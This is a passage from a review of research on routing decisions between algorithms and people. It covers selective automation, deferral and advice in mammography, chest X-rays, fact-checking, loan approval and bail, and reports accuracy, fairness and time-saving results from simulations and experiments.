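| Mammograms, New York, one reader | 96.7%, 84.5% | 86.7%, 70.0% | 96.7%, 90.9% |
| Chest X-rays for tuberculosis, Dhaka, third of five algorithms | 89.4%, 62.4% | 89.7%, 62.7% | 89.2%, 67.7% |

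The UK test used mammograms from 25,856 women. Normally, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third sometimes arbitrates. Dvijotham and colleagues reported 25% fewer false positives than with this double reading, no increase in missed cancers, and a fall in human reads per case from 2.1 to 0.7. The specificities in the table imply a smaller cut in false positives, about 20%. Unlike the second gain in the eye study, this improvement did not depend on giving the freed time to harder cases, so the hospital could keep the time saved.

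The tuberculosis results are the most instructive because CoDoC failed on some of them. The archive covered 23,954 people in Dhaka, and the task was to decide from an X-ray who needed a laboratory test. CoDoC reduced false positives by 5–15% for three of five commercial algorithms, but it did not significantly improve on the two best. To test whether a better rule would have helped, the researchers trained CoDoC on the test cases themselves and allowed up to ten separate bands of scores for deferral. It still gained almost nothing. No rule based on those two algorithms' scores alone could have made triage worthwhile, although a rule that also used the image might have.

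Later simulations have mostly kept the design and changed the score or the task. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a Dutch simulation on 41,469 past mammograms. The algorithm produced a probability of cancer and a separate measure of its uncertainty, because neural networks tend to be overconfident. It decided the 38% of cases on which it was certain, and two radiologists read the others. Recalls stayed at about 24 per 1,000 women and detected cancers at just under 7 per 1,000. Only one cancer that radiologists had found would have gone undetected. The algorithm would have made about a fifth of the recalls by itself. Many women may not want this, since most prefer at least one radiologist to read their mammogram. For liver cancer, *AI enhanced diagnostic accuracy and workload reduction in hepatocellular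 carcinoma screening* simulated four ways of splitting ultrasound images between algorithms and radiologists, and the best cut the reading workload by 54.5%.

Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, note that most research on learning to defer simulates its human readers. They instead used an archive of 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without an algorithm's assistance. Ordinary deferral, which sends each case to either the algorithm or a radiologist, reached 92.0% accuracy. This was the same as the algorithm alone and no better than radiologists with assistance, who reached 92.3%. Accuracy rose to 97.5% when the router could also send a case to a radiologist together with the algorithm's output, which combines selective automation with selective advice.

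The archive is small, and the researchers had to pool the radiologists into one composite reader. A router given only the condition did as well as any that also used the image, so the gain came from matching readers to conditions. Sun and colleagues found the same ranking on two larger archives, but had to simulate the assisted readings.

*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) applies the method to AI agents, which work through a case in several steps. It simulates deferral by two agents on 546 past hospital admissions. One agent defers when its confidence in its diagnosis is low, and the other defers when five runs on the same patient disagree too much.

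### Accuracy gaps between groups

An average can improve while some people fare worse. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this on five data sets in which algorithms pick up misleading shortcuts. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs on a chest X-ray. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so an algorithm can learn to detect the tube instead and classify patients who have fluid but no tube as healthy. These patients matter most, because doctors may not have diagnosed or treated them yet.

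Abstention does not solve this problem, because the algorithm makes the mistake with high confidence. A threshold removes low-confidence answers, whether right or wrong. If the algorithm's errors for a group mostly have high confidence and its correct answers mostly have low confidence, the threshold removes most of the correct answers and keeps most of the errors. These invented figures show the effect.

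| Patients | Number | Accuracy with no abstention | Cases still answered | Accuracy on those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut works | 900 | 90% | 720 | 97% |
| Fluid but no tube | 100 | 40% | 55 | 27% |
| All | 1,000 | 85% | 775 | 92% |

The real results were usually milder. Accuracy for the worst-served group fell steadily as the algorithm abstained more only on a set of celebrity photographs. On a set of sentence pairs, that group's accuracy rose from 65% to 75% when the algorithm decided only half the cases, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%. Jones and colleagues proved that, for bell-shaped distributions of confidence, abstaining more raises a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below.

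They measured accuracy on the cases the algorithm covered, but a group's overall accuracy, counting both the algorithm's and the radiologist's decisions, can move in the opposite direction. In the table, the algorithm alone misses 60 of the 100 patients without a tube. Under triage it misses 40, and a radiologist reads the other 45. If the radiologist gets 90% of these right, the total is 44 or 45 misses. A radiologist who read all 100 with the same accuracy would miss only ten. Triage would therefore help this group if it replaced full automation, but harm it if it replaced a radiologist reading every case.

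One remedy is to train the algorithm to minimise its loss on whichever group it serves worst. When Jones and colleagues did so, abstention raised accuracy for the worst-served groups too, but this training requires a record of each person's group. Another remedy is for the algorithm to abstain when a prediction looks discriminatory, as well as when it is uncertain. In *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025), when an algorithm that predicted incomes abstained only when uncertain, its false negative rates for white men and black women differed by 40 percentage points. With both rules, the range across groups halved to 20 points.

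Changing the confidence score is less dependable. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, compared two scores on photographs of birds against land or water. The usual score measures the lead of the top answer over the runner-up, and with it, coverage of the least-covered group was 13 to 22 points below the average. Using the strength of the top answer alone cut this gap to between 4 and 6 points but increased errors overall. On a second set of photographs, the same switch raised the error rate in the worst-served group by 5 to 7 points, and for one of three models it did no better than adding random noise to the usual score.

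Some groups' cases are also sent to a person more often than others'. In the Dutch mammogram simulation, younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain score. CoDoC deferred more often for women over 70, even though it had no access to the women's ages. The algorithm was less accurate than the radiologists for this group, so deferral recovered much of the lost accuracy. In *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), which tests predictions of how pupils will answer questions, abstention rates were similar by gender, at 19–22%, but rose from 15–18% for younger pupils to 22–29% for older ones. Sending a case to a person helps only if that person is good at the task. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) makes this point about sentencing, where women and people from racialised communities may more often face a judge who has no output from the algorithm.

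A fair algorithm and a fair expert can combine into an unfair system. *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (2024) proves this with an example of four people, two in each of two groups. In the first group, the algorithm is right about one person and the expert about the other. In the second, both are right about the same person and wrong about the other. Each is therefore right half the time in both groups. The best routing rule gets everyone in the first group right but only half of the second, because there the algorithm and the expert are wrong about the same person. An organisation that tests its algorithm and its staff separately would not find this gap. Common fairness tests for medical imaging would also miss it, because they leave deferral out, according to *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation*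 (2026).

### What simulations cannot show

Every result above assumes, like the 1,000-case example, that people judge the remaining cases as well as they did before. The radiologists in the UK archive read ordinary screening mammograms, most of them normal, but under triage they would see a different mix of cases. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) measured how deferral changes the mix, using chest X-rays on which only about 3% of the training cases showed a collapsed lung. The study tested three deferral methods, one of them based on Raghu and colleagues' comparison. When people received 10% of all cases, these methods sent them between 38% and 48% of the collapsed lungs. An experiment in the same study found that people classify less accurately when one kind of case dominates the mix.

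A simulation also needs a right answer for every case, and archives often lack one. In the New York mammogram data, a woman counted as having cancer only if a biopsy within 120 days found it. Of 14,148 examinations, 13,780 had no biopsy, and the simulation treated all of these as free of cancer. If the algorithm flagged a tumour that the radiologist had missed, the simulation could count the algorithm as wrong and the radiologist as right. The UK data are better because they follow each woman for 39 months. The problem is worse in bail decisions, because detained defendants had no chance to break the terms of release.

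Simulations on past cases count only the errors that someone chose to label. A radiologist who checks a chest X-ray for tuberculosis may notice another disease, but the simulation in Dhaka did not count such findings. If the algorithm handled those cases instead, the radiologist's additional findings would be lost, but the measured accuracy would not change.

Finally, simulations on past cases are informative only if future cases resemble them. The Dutch mammograms date from 2003 to 2018, and equipment and patients change. Dvijotham and colleagues tested this by applying an algorithm trained elsewhere to women at a new American screening centre. The algorithm's accuracy dropped, but CoDoC still beat both it and the radiologists after being refitted on new local cases with known outcomes. That result depended on the refitting, so a hospital would have to keep collecting such cases and updating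 the routing rule. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, called the research purely theoretical and said that none of it took place in real clinical settings. Some breast screening services have since used such algorithms in practice, as in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, but even that study simulated some of the workflows it compared.

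## Experiments that compare triage with full automation and full advice

An experiment can record what people decide when they work under the design being tested, which a simulation on past cases cannot do. Most experiments have tested full advice, with discouraging results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with an algorithm did worse than the people or the algorithm alone, whichever was better. They usually did better than people alone, so a hospital that compares its doctors' decisions before and after they get advice can see an improvement even if the algorithm alone would have done better still.

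Within this average, the combination tended to beat both people and the algorithm when people were more accurate to begin with, and to fall short of the algorithm when the algorithm was more accurate. The type of task also mattered. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) describes losses as typical of decisions and gains as typical of creative work such as writing.

These comparisons are between experiments with different tasks. To find out whether the same split exists between cases within one task, researchers have to measure people's accuracy at each level of the algorithm's confidence.

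### Comparing people with the score they see

Agarwal and colleagues do this in their study of policies that automate some cases and pass on the others, which they extended in August 2026. Take a yes-or-no question and a calibrated score x, the probability that the answer is "yes". Let V(x) be the share of cases that people get right when they see the score x. If the office simply follows the score, it is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. So the rule is

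automate a case with score x if max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

The table applies this rule to estimates from their experiment, in which people judged whether statements were true.

| Score shown | People's accuracy, V(x) | Accuracy of following the score | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 73% | 76% | Algorithm |
| 0.50 | 62% | 50% | People |
| 0.57 | 64% | 57% | People |
| 0.65 | 67% | 65% | People |
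| 0.81 | 79% | 81% | Algorithm |

If people used the score perfectly, V(x) would never fall below max(x, 1 − x). Automating can therefore improve accuracy only if people misuse advice.

The shape of V also determines how much to tell people about the cases they keep. Suppose that scores of 0.24 and 0.81 are equally common. People who see the exact scores get 73% and 79% right, or 76% on average. If the office hides the scores and says only that about half of these statements are true, V predicts that people will get between 62% and 64% right. When V curves upwards like this at both ends, showing the exact score is always at least as good as giving less precise information. If scores near 0 or 1 made people stop making an effort, V could bend the other way, and hiding some scores would then help.

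All of this assumes that the algorithm can affect people's accuracy only through the probability they learn from it, not through the wording or how the office arrived at that probability. For example, people told that 57% of the remaining statements are true should do as well as people shown a score of 0.57 for a single statement. If this holds, an office can measure V once, under full advice, and predict how any routing rule would perform without trying it.

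It also changes a calculation that earlier work on triage made by assuming that human accuracy is fixed. Suppose the algorithm marks every statement with a score above 0.58 as true. A larger share of the remaining statements is then false. People who don't know this will call too many of them true, and their record under the old mix of statements suggests they would get 61.2% right. If they learn the new proportion, they can adjust, and V predicts 65.3%. Nobody tested this rule on participants, but the four-point gap shows how much the fixed-accuracy assumption can matter.

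### The fact-checking experiment

The experiment had two stages. In July 2024, 1,501 American adults each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia, about 65% of which were true. For each statement they saw a score from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that had no internet access in this study. The researchers had calibrated its scores against the known answers. Participants could search the web, earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and learned the right answer after each statement.

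With full advice, people judged 73.5% of the statements correctly, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have got right by copying the algorithm. But they were less accurate than the algorithm when its score was below 0.33 or above 0.69, and more accurate in between. According to these estimates, the best policy was to automate the cases with scores in the two outer ranges and have people decide the rest with the score shown.

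Agarwal and colleagues also worked out the best policy if people never see a score. It automates slightly more cases, those with scores up to 0.39 or from 0.68 upwards. At the edge of the middle region, a person who sees the score does exactly as well as the algorithm. Without the score, that person does worse, so the algorithm should decide the case.

In September 2024 the researchers tested these predictions on 2,000 new participants. Each judged 40 statements in random order, eight under each of five designs. The table shows four of the designs and, for comparison, full automation. The time is an average over all statements, counting automated statements as zero.

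| Design | Predicted accuracy | Accuracy in the second stage | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| Full advice | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| Full automation | – | 73.3% | none |
| Selective automation, no advice on the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| Selective automation, advice on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

Triage with advice beat full advice by 2.6 percentage points and full automation by 1.6, and both differences were far larger than chance would explain. The 0.2-point difference between the two versions of triage could easily be due to chance. Once the algorithm had decided the cases it was confident about, its uncertain scores on the others were of almost no use to people. An office in this position could have its staff decide the remaining cases without seeing the scores and lose very little.

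The accuracy figures for triage are partly calculated. Participants never saw the automated statements, so the researchers estimated the algorithm's accuracy on those from its calibrated scores and combined it with participants' accuracy on the rest. This is reasonable when the scores are well calibrated, as they were here by construction. An office whose scores had drifted out of calibration would get lower accuracy than the table shows.

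The predictions came within 1.6 points of the results for every design. The largest error was for people alone, who did better than V predicted, probably because statements on which the algorithm is confident are also a little easier for people. This slightly violates the assumption behind the method. Full advice did worse than predicted, scoring 1.2 points less than in the first stage, possibly because participants in the second stage judged more statements and worked faster.

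### Time saved

Automating some statements and giving people advice on the rest cut human time by 55% compared with full advice. The saving came from the statements that nobody had to read. People checked about 45% of the statements. Their time averaged 20 seconds over all statements, or about 44 seconds for each one they checked, which is close to the average under full advice.

Advice alone saved much less time. Participants spent only four seconds less per statement with a score than without one, and they were slightly less likely to look anything up. They responded to the algorithm's confidence, spending about 40% less time on statements with a score of 1 than on those with a score of 0.5. People who stop checking cannot catch the algorithm's mistakes, so the researchers also estimated how much worse people's own information became as a result. The overall effect was close to zero and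 was noticeable only for statements with scores below 0.25.

Triage is more accurate than full automation but takes more human time. Over 1,000 statements, selective automation with advice yields 16 more correct answers than full automation and needs about five and a half hours of checking, or about 20 minutes per extra correct answer. Whether that time is well spent depends on how serious an error is: it would be absurd for trivia but easily justified for a medical diagnosis.

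### Why people under-responded

Participants may have overruled good advice because they trusted the algorithm too little or themselves too much. Accuracy alone cannot show which, but the probabilities they reported suggest overconfidence. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true, and of those they rated as certainly true, 16% were false.

To separate the two mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues estimated what participants had learned on their own from the design without scores, then worked out how they combined it with a score when they had one. A simple version of the model is

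log-odds of the final judgement = b × log-odds of the score + c × log-odds from the person's own information

The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p / (1 − p). If true and false statements are equally common and the two sources are independent, the correct weights are b = 1 and c = 1. The estimates were 0.8 for the algorithm and 1.6 for people's own information. Participants gave the algorithm about the right weight, but treated their own research as much stronger evidence than it was.

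In a fuller version of the model, correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy under full advice by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight on the algorithm would add only 0.1. Perfect use of both sources would add 2.2. The researchers had not registered this analysis in advance, and it assumes that everyone combines information in the same way. Still, it suggests that building trust in the algorithm would have done little for these participants, and that they needed a better sense of how often they themselves were wrong.

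An office could compensate for this discounting by exaggerating the scores, for example by showing people 1.0 when the score is 0.8. The researchers calculated that this would raise accuracy to 74.7% as long as people didn't realize the scores were exaggerated. Once people learned what the scores really meant, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, slightly lower than with unaltered scores, because exaggeration removes information.

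### What a stronger algorithm changes

GPT-4o is long out of date. Because V describes people, not the algorithm, Agarwal and colleagues could combine it with scores from GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model from mid-2026, to predict how triage would work today. They ran the new model on 5,000 of the statements, and the table shows the results for the version with web search.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
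|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of full automation | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| Predicted accuracy of full advice | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Share of statements left to people under the best triage | 45.5% | 13.9% |
| Predicted gain of triage over full automation | 2.3 points | 0.4 points |

Full advice goes from slightly better than full automation to more than three points worse, because people who second-guess an algorithm do more harm when it is usually right. Triage avoids this harm, but its advantage over full automation nearly disappears. Triage still leaves about one statement in seven to people, but most of these have scores near the edge of the middle region, where people are hardly better than the algorithm.

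Human time per statement also falls, so triage remains more worthwhile than the 0.4 points alone would suggest. If people spend 44 seconds on each statement they check, each extra correct answer takes about 15 minutes of human work with GPT-4o and about 25 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

These predictions use data on people from July 2024, and no one checked statements with the new model. Even for GPT-4o, the predicted gain of 2.3 points is larger than the 1.6 points found in the second stage. People who have spent two years using much better language models might now defer to them more, which would raise V for confident scores and narrow the range worth automating. Participants might also consult their own AI system without saying so, which would give them different information for the task.

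At this level of accuracy, flaws in the answer key also matter. The researchers examined 20 of the new model's apparent errors and traced 12 to wrong or ambiguous labels. The other eight were the model's mistakes. If that ratio holds in general, much of the apparent room for improvement comes from faulty labels. The effect on the value of people's checks is unclear, because the same labels also affect V.

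### Radiologists who read the same image as the algorithm

The participants in the fact-checking experiment were amateurs with access to a search engine. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) studied 227 professional radiologists reading chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The study randomly varied whether the radiologists saw the algorithm's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. Accuracy here means agreement with a standard set by five experienced chest specialists.

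The algorithm was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, even though it had no clinical history. Seeing its output moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to it but did not make the estimates more accurate on average. It also made the radiologists 4% slower. The clinical history did reduce the average distance between their estimates and the specialists' verdict, by 4%.

The average effect was zero because gains and losses cancelled out. Advice helped when the algorithm predicted with high confidence that a patient did not have the condition, and did harm when its prediction was uncertain. Since advice cannot harm someone who uses it correctly, the radiologists must have been misusing it.

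Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists made two mistakes when using the algorithm's score. The radiologists under-responded to it, giving an estimated weight of 0.26 to the algorithm and 0.88 to their own opinion. They also treated the score as independent evidence, even though the algorithm looks at the same image they do. This is a form of the correlation neglect that Amin and colleagues study in theory.

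For example, suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a faint shadow on the image leads a radiologist to put the chance at 30%. The algorithm also gives 30%, because of the same shadow. The score adds no new information, so the estimate should stay at 30%. But a radiologist who treats the score as separate evidence and gives it full weight will raise the estimate to 62%. At the low weight radiologists gave the algorithm in the experiment, the estimate would rise to about 40%, which is still too high. The experiment showed this pattern for scores between 0.2 and 0.6, where advice raised the radiologists' estimates on average, although using the information correctly would have lowered them.

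The researchers then used the data to design a triage system that assigns each case to the algorithm alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist with advice. They priced a radiologist's time at $10 per patient and varied the cost of a missed diagnosis. For airspace opacity, a common finding, the algorithm should take nearly all cases if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss costs far more, radiologists should take up to 51% of cases, most of them without advice. The most accurate version of this system made better decisions than radiologists reading every case, and it saved $4.90 of the $10 per patient.

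No radiologist worked under this system, so its estimated performance depends on the usual assumption that a new mix of cases would not change radiologists' accuracy. The algorithm also dates from 2019. But the finding that advice on uncertain cases does harm is hard to dismiss, and it strengthens the argument for withholding advice on the cases that triage usually leaves to people.

### Loan specialists with nothing to add

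In some tasks, people know nothing that the algorithm doesn't. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) deliberately created such a task in *Calibrated Coarsening*. They asked 149 American loan specialists, with an average of 12 years' experience, to approve or deny simplified versions of real loan applications whose outcomes were known. The algorithm had every detail the specialists saw, and much more training data. Following it would have given the right answer 82% of the time.

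Each specialist decided ten applications under each of five conditions.

| What the specialist saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Application only | 68% |
| Application and exact score | 70% |
| Whether the score was above 30% | 69% |
| Whether the score was above 50% | 74% |
| Whether the score was above 70% | 67% |

Accuracy was two points higher with the exact score than with no advice, but this difference could be chance. Approving every application would have been right 66% of the time. Showing only "above 50%" or "below 50%" gave accuracy four points higher than the exact score, although it contains less information, and specialists decided about 7% faster.

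Suppose an application has a score of 55% and the specialist has a poor impression of the applicant. A specialist who sees the exact score can easily overrule it because it is so close to 50%. A specialist who sees only the message "above 50%" is more likely to approve, because the message covers scores from 51% to 99%, and their average is well above 55%. The drawback is that a score of 95% produces the same message, which is weaker evidence for approval than the exact score. A threshold of 50% works because the right decision changes at that point. With a threshold of 30% or 70%, the message often pushes people towards the wrong decision.

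This seems to contradict the fact-checking experiment, where V implied that blurring the scores could not help. One of the five designs there showed people only three possible values, 24%, 57% and 81%. They got 72.5% right, which is not statistically different from the 72.3% they got with exact scores. The results probably differ because fact-checkers could find things out for themselves. People who have useful information can use an exact score to judge how much evidence they need before overruling it. Without such information, every departure from the algorithm is a mistake on average, so the best message is the one that makes people follow it most often. When Agarwal and colleagues recalculated the best advice from their own data as if agreement with the algorithm were the only goal, they got a two-way message that split the scores at 0.52, much like the one that worked for loans.

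An office that is allowed to automate the loan task fully should not use triage for it. These specialists could not be expected to beat the algorithm at any score, so full automation does eight points better than the best form of advice. Dreyfuss and Hoong developed their method for lenders who must keep a person in charge, for legal or other reasons. A real loan officer who interviews applicants might also know things that a simplified form leaves out.

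### Judges and risk scores

The experiments described so far used past cases, so the answers did not affect the people in them. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, used a trial in a working court in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomised whether the judge saw a defendant's Public Safety Assessment before deciding on bail.

Randomisation gets round the problem of missing outcomes in bail cases when the aim is to compare two ways of deciding. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants. Without the risk score, the judge releases 700 without cash bail, and 200 of them break the terms of release. With it, the judge releases 720, and 210 break the terms. The two groups contain the same mix of people, apart from chance. So the score led the judge to spare ten more people an unnecessary bail and to release ten more who went on to break the terms.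 If both kinds of error count equally, the score made no difference. (The numbers are invented.)

In the real trial, the recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Replacing the judge with the algorithm or with a large language model would have made them worse. Missing outcomes are a bigger problem for full automation, because an algorithm would release some people whom the judge did not release, so the data give only a range of possible error rates.

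The researchers can also use the method to decide when to provide recommendations. They can repeat the comparison within groups of defendants, for example by age or type of charge, and give the judge a recommendation only in groups where it reduces errors. This is selective advice with a routing rule learned from a trial. Unlike the rule that Noti and Chen tested, it doesn't require the judge to record a first opinion on each case. The trial must be large, because splitting defendants into groups leaves fewer in each, and a real benefit is hard to distinguish from luck in a small group.

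### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Could people know something the algorithm did not? | Full advice compared with people alone | Algorithm alone compared with people alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | Yes, from web searches | Better | Better |
| Chest X-rays | Yes, from clinical history | No different on average | Better than most radiologists |
| Loans | No | No clear difference with exact scores, better with a 50% threshold | Much better |
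| Bail | Yes, from the hearing | No different | Worse |

Much of the variation in results comes from what people know that the algorithm doesn't. Triage beats full automation only if people outperform the algorithm on some identifiable set of cases. Fact-checkers could look things up, radiologists had the patient's history, and the judge could see what happened in the courtroom. The loan specialists had no additional information, so sending them cases didn't help.

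The overlap between people's judgements and the algorithm's explains why advice helped fact-checkers but not radiologists. In the fact-checking experiment, people's unaided judgements correlated only weakly with the algorithm's scores, at 0.13 among true statements and 0.20 among false ones, so treating the two as independent was nearly correct. Doing so was a serious error for radiologists, because their judgements and the algorithm's were based on the same image.

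The fact-checkers and radiologists also under-responded to the algorithm for different reasons. For example, if a person's own information suggests a 25% chance of "yes" and the algorithm's score is 80%, the correct combined estimate is 57%, assuming the two are independent and the answers are equally common. The fact-checkers' weights give 34% and the radiologists' give 35%, so both groups would wrongly answer "no". The fact-checkers put too much weight on their own research, while the radiologists put too little on the algorithm. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and listen more readily. Two experiments with different tasks, algorithms and pay cannot establish this. But the difference matters for training, because the fact-checkers would benefit from learning the limits of their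 own judgment, and the radiologists from seeing evidence of the algorithm's record.

Triage works around both mistakes because it requires only an estimate of how accurate people are at each score, not an explanation of why they err. That is probably why selective automation looks good for both fact-checking and chest X-rays, although people made different mistakes in the two tasks.

### Independent judgements with a tie-breaker

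An office can also keep people from misusing an algorithm's advice by never showing it to them. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) study a design they call the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an algorithm judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides, also without seeing the algorithm's answer. The result is the same as a majority vote between two people and an algorithm, but the office needs the second person only when the first two answers differ.

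This is not triage, since a person judges every case. It resembles the double reading of mammograms, with an algorithm in place of the second radiologist. If all errors are independent, people are right with probability p and the algorithm with probability a, then

accuracy = p·a + p·(1 − a)·p + (1 − p)·a·p

The first term covers cases where both are right. In the second the algorithm is wrong and the second person backs the first, and in the third the second person backs the algorithm. With full advice, the accuracy of a person who forms an opinion and then sees the algorithm's is

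accuracy = p·a + p·(1 − a)·(1 − F) + (1 − p)·a·H

H is how often people switch to the algorithm's answer when it is right and they are wrong, and F is how often they switch when it is wrong and they are right. The two formulas differ only in what happens after a disagreement.

Berger and colleagues compared the designs on ten sets of past judgements, with more than 41,000 decisions on subjects including skin cancer, colonoscopies, faked videos and rearrest. The tree was more accurate in all ten, by 4.45 percentage points on average. This was because people switched to the algorithm's answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right and they were wrong, while a second person who had not committed to an answer sided with the algorithm in 71% of such cases.

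The same stubbornness helps people when the algorithm is wrong. In those cases, people who had the correct answer kept it 80% of the time, while the tie-breaker supported it only 47% of the time. The tree was therefore about 12 points less accurate than advice on the cases the algorithm got wrong, and about 10 points more accurate on the others. It was more accurate overall because the algorithm was right on 77% of cases. An office that worries most about the algorithm's mistakes, because they are severe or fall on one group of people, might prefer advice despite its lower average accuracy.

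The tree also needs competent people to beat full automation. If the algorithm is right 77% of the time, the formula implies that people must be right about 65% of the time. In one data set, on fake hotel reviews, people were right just 51% of the time. The tree still beat plain advice there, but lost to three of the seven versions in which the algorithm also gave explanations or examples. Of all 16 comparisons with such explained advice, the tree was clearly better in 11.

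Berger and colleagues built the tree by pairing judgements that people had already made alone, so no one in the study had to disagree with a colleague or an algorithm. The second person had seen the full range of cases and didn't know that a dispute existed. A real tie-breaker would see only disputed cases, which are harder, and would soon realise that the cases were disputed. The tree also used more labour, because it called on a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, while each advised person worked alone.

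The difference in labour is even larger when the tree is compared with triage, which the study did not test. With the accuracies from the fact-checking experiment, 68.9% for people and 73.3% for the algorithm, the formula gives the tree an accuracy of 78.9%, four points above the best selective automation. This figure is optimistic, because people and the algorithm tend to find the same statements hard, and two people overlap even more. The office would need about 1.4 human judgements per statement for the tree, compared with 0.45 for selective automation.

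## How people decide when the algorithm covers only some cases

In the hybrid confirmation tree, people never see the algorithm's answer. In triage, they usually know that an algorithm is in use and that it has left a particular case to them. This knowledge can change what they decide, but the routing rules and most of the simulations assume that it doesn't.

### A notice in place of a wrong prediction

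Jabbour and colleagues tested this assumption on 259 clinicians in nine American states. Most were doctors, and the rest were mainly physician assistants and nurse practitioners. Each read nine cases based on real hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, a severe shortness of breath. The condition has three common causes, each with a standard treatment: antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure, and steroids for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). A patient can have any combination of the three, or none, so every case required three separate decisions.

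The clinicians decided the first three cases without the algorithm. On the other six, the algorithm scored each cause from 0 to 100, and in three of those cases at least one score was misleading. One group of clinicians saw every score, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the misleading ones. Before continuing, clinicians in the second group had to confirm that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition, and that they should judge for themselves.

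The researchers chose which scores to withhold by looking up the right answers, then added a little noise, so that about 11% of the withheld scores were correct. Real routing rules are unlikely to find errors this reliably. The experiment therefore tests how people respond when the algorithm abstains at almost exactly the right times.

The table covers only the decisions for which the algorithm's score was misleading.

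| | No algorithm | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld, with a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| False negatives (condition left untreated) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| False positives (unneeded treatment) | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Seeing wrong predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 12 percentage points, an example of automation bias. Withholding those predictions returned unneeded treatment to its level without an algorithm, but clinicians left just as many conditions untreated as when they saw the wrong predictions. The difference in accuracy between 55% and 62% could be due to chance. The rise in false negatives from 31% to 42% was statistically significant, but measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed it.

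The benefit of the notice depends on how harmful undertreatment is compared with overtreatment. At the rates in the table, for 100 conditions that need treatment and 100 that don't, clinicians would make 71 errors without an algorithm, 96 with wrong predictions and 83 with the notice. Withholding the predictions therefore removes about half of the added errors. If leaving a condition untreated counts three times as much as treating one needlessly, the weighted totals are 133, 178 and 167, and withholding removes only about a quarter of the added harm. Jabbour and colleagues think undertreatment may well be the more harmful error in these patients. Even so, the notice is better than wrong predictions unless an untreated condition counts more than 14 times as much as an unneeded treatment.

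Every clinician decided the unaided cases first, so practice or tiredness could explain part of the difference from the baseline. Comparing the two groups that had the algorithm with each other avoids this problem, but the researchers tested each group only against the baseline.

### Reading silence as "no disease"

Jabbour and colleagues suggest two reasons for the extra false negatives. Clinicians may have taken a deferral to mean that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had just confirmed that it did not mean this. They may also have shown availability bias, the tendency to judge something as more likely when it comes to mind easily. For example, the algorithm might score heart failure at 90 and COPD at 15, and defer on pneumonia. A clinician who sees a good explanation for the patient's breathlessness on the screen may treat the heart failure and stop there, although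 the patient also has pneumonia.

The right remedy depends on which of the two explanations is correct. If clinicians misread the message, training or better wording might be enough. If the visible scores draw attention away from the condition without a score, the software might have to hide all three scores, or ask for a judgement on each condition before showing any. The study did not test any of these remedies.

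Neither explanation fully fits the results. If clinicians read silence as "no disease", they should treat less often whether or not treatment is needed. But the rate of unneeded treatment was 41%, against 40% without an algorithm. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a fall, since the uncertainty range around the 41% is 19% to 68%. Clinicians also rated cases as slightly harder when the algorithm deferred than when there was no algorithm, so the deferral notice does not seem to have reassured them.

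Experience with decision-support tools may affect how clinicians respond to the notice. The 181 clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice were 64% accurate alone, 52% with wrong predictions and 55% with the notice, and their false negative rate rose from 30% alone to 43% with the notice. The 78 who had used one were 61% accurate alone, 52% with wrong predictions and 61% with the notice, and their false negative rate was almost the same with the notice (37%) as alone (35%). Perhaps people learn what an abstention means by using these tools.

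This comparison was exploratory, and the researchers did not test it for significance. The experienced clinicians were also older, and more of them were men and doctors. Being a doctor probably did not protect them, since doctors as a group lost 10 points to wrong predictions and regained only 2 with the notice, while the physician assistants and nurse practitioners lost 18 and regained 13.

### A notice on a hard photograph

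In an earlier experiment, telling people that the algorithm had abstained helped them. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked people whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. About seven in ten do not, because heat or wind often sets off the camera. The researchers designed a system that would decide 99% of the images and leave 1% to people, and estimated that it would cut the human work from about 300 hours a month to about three.

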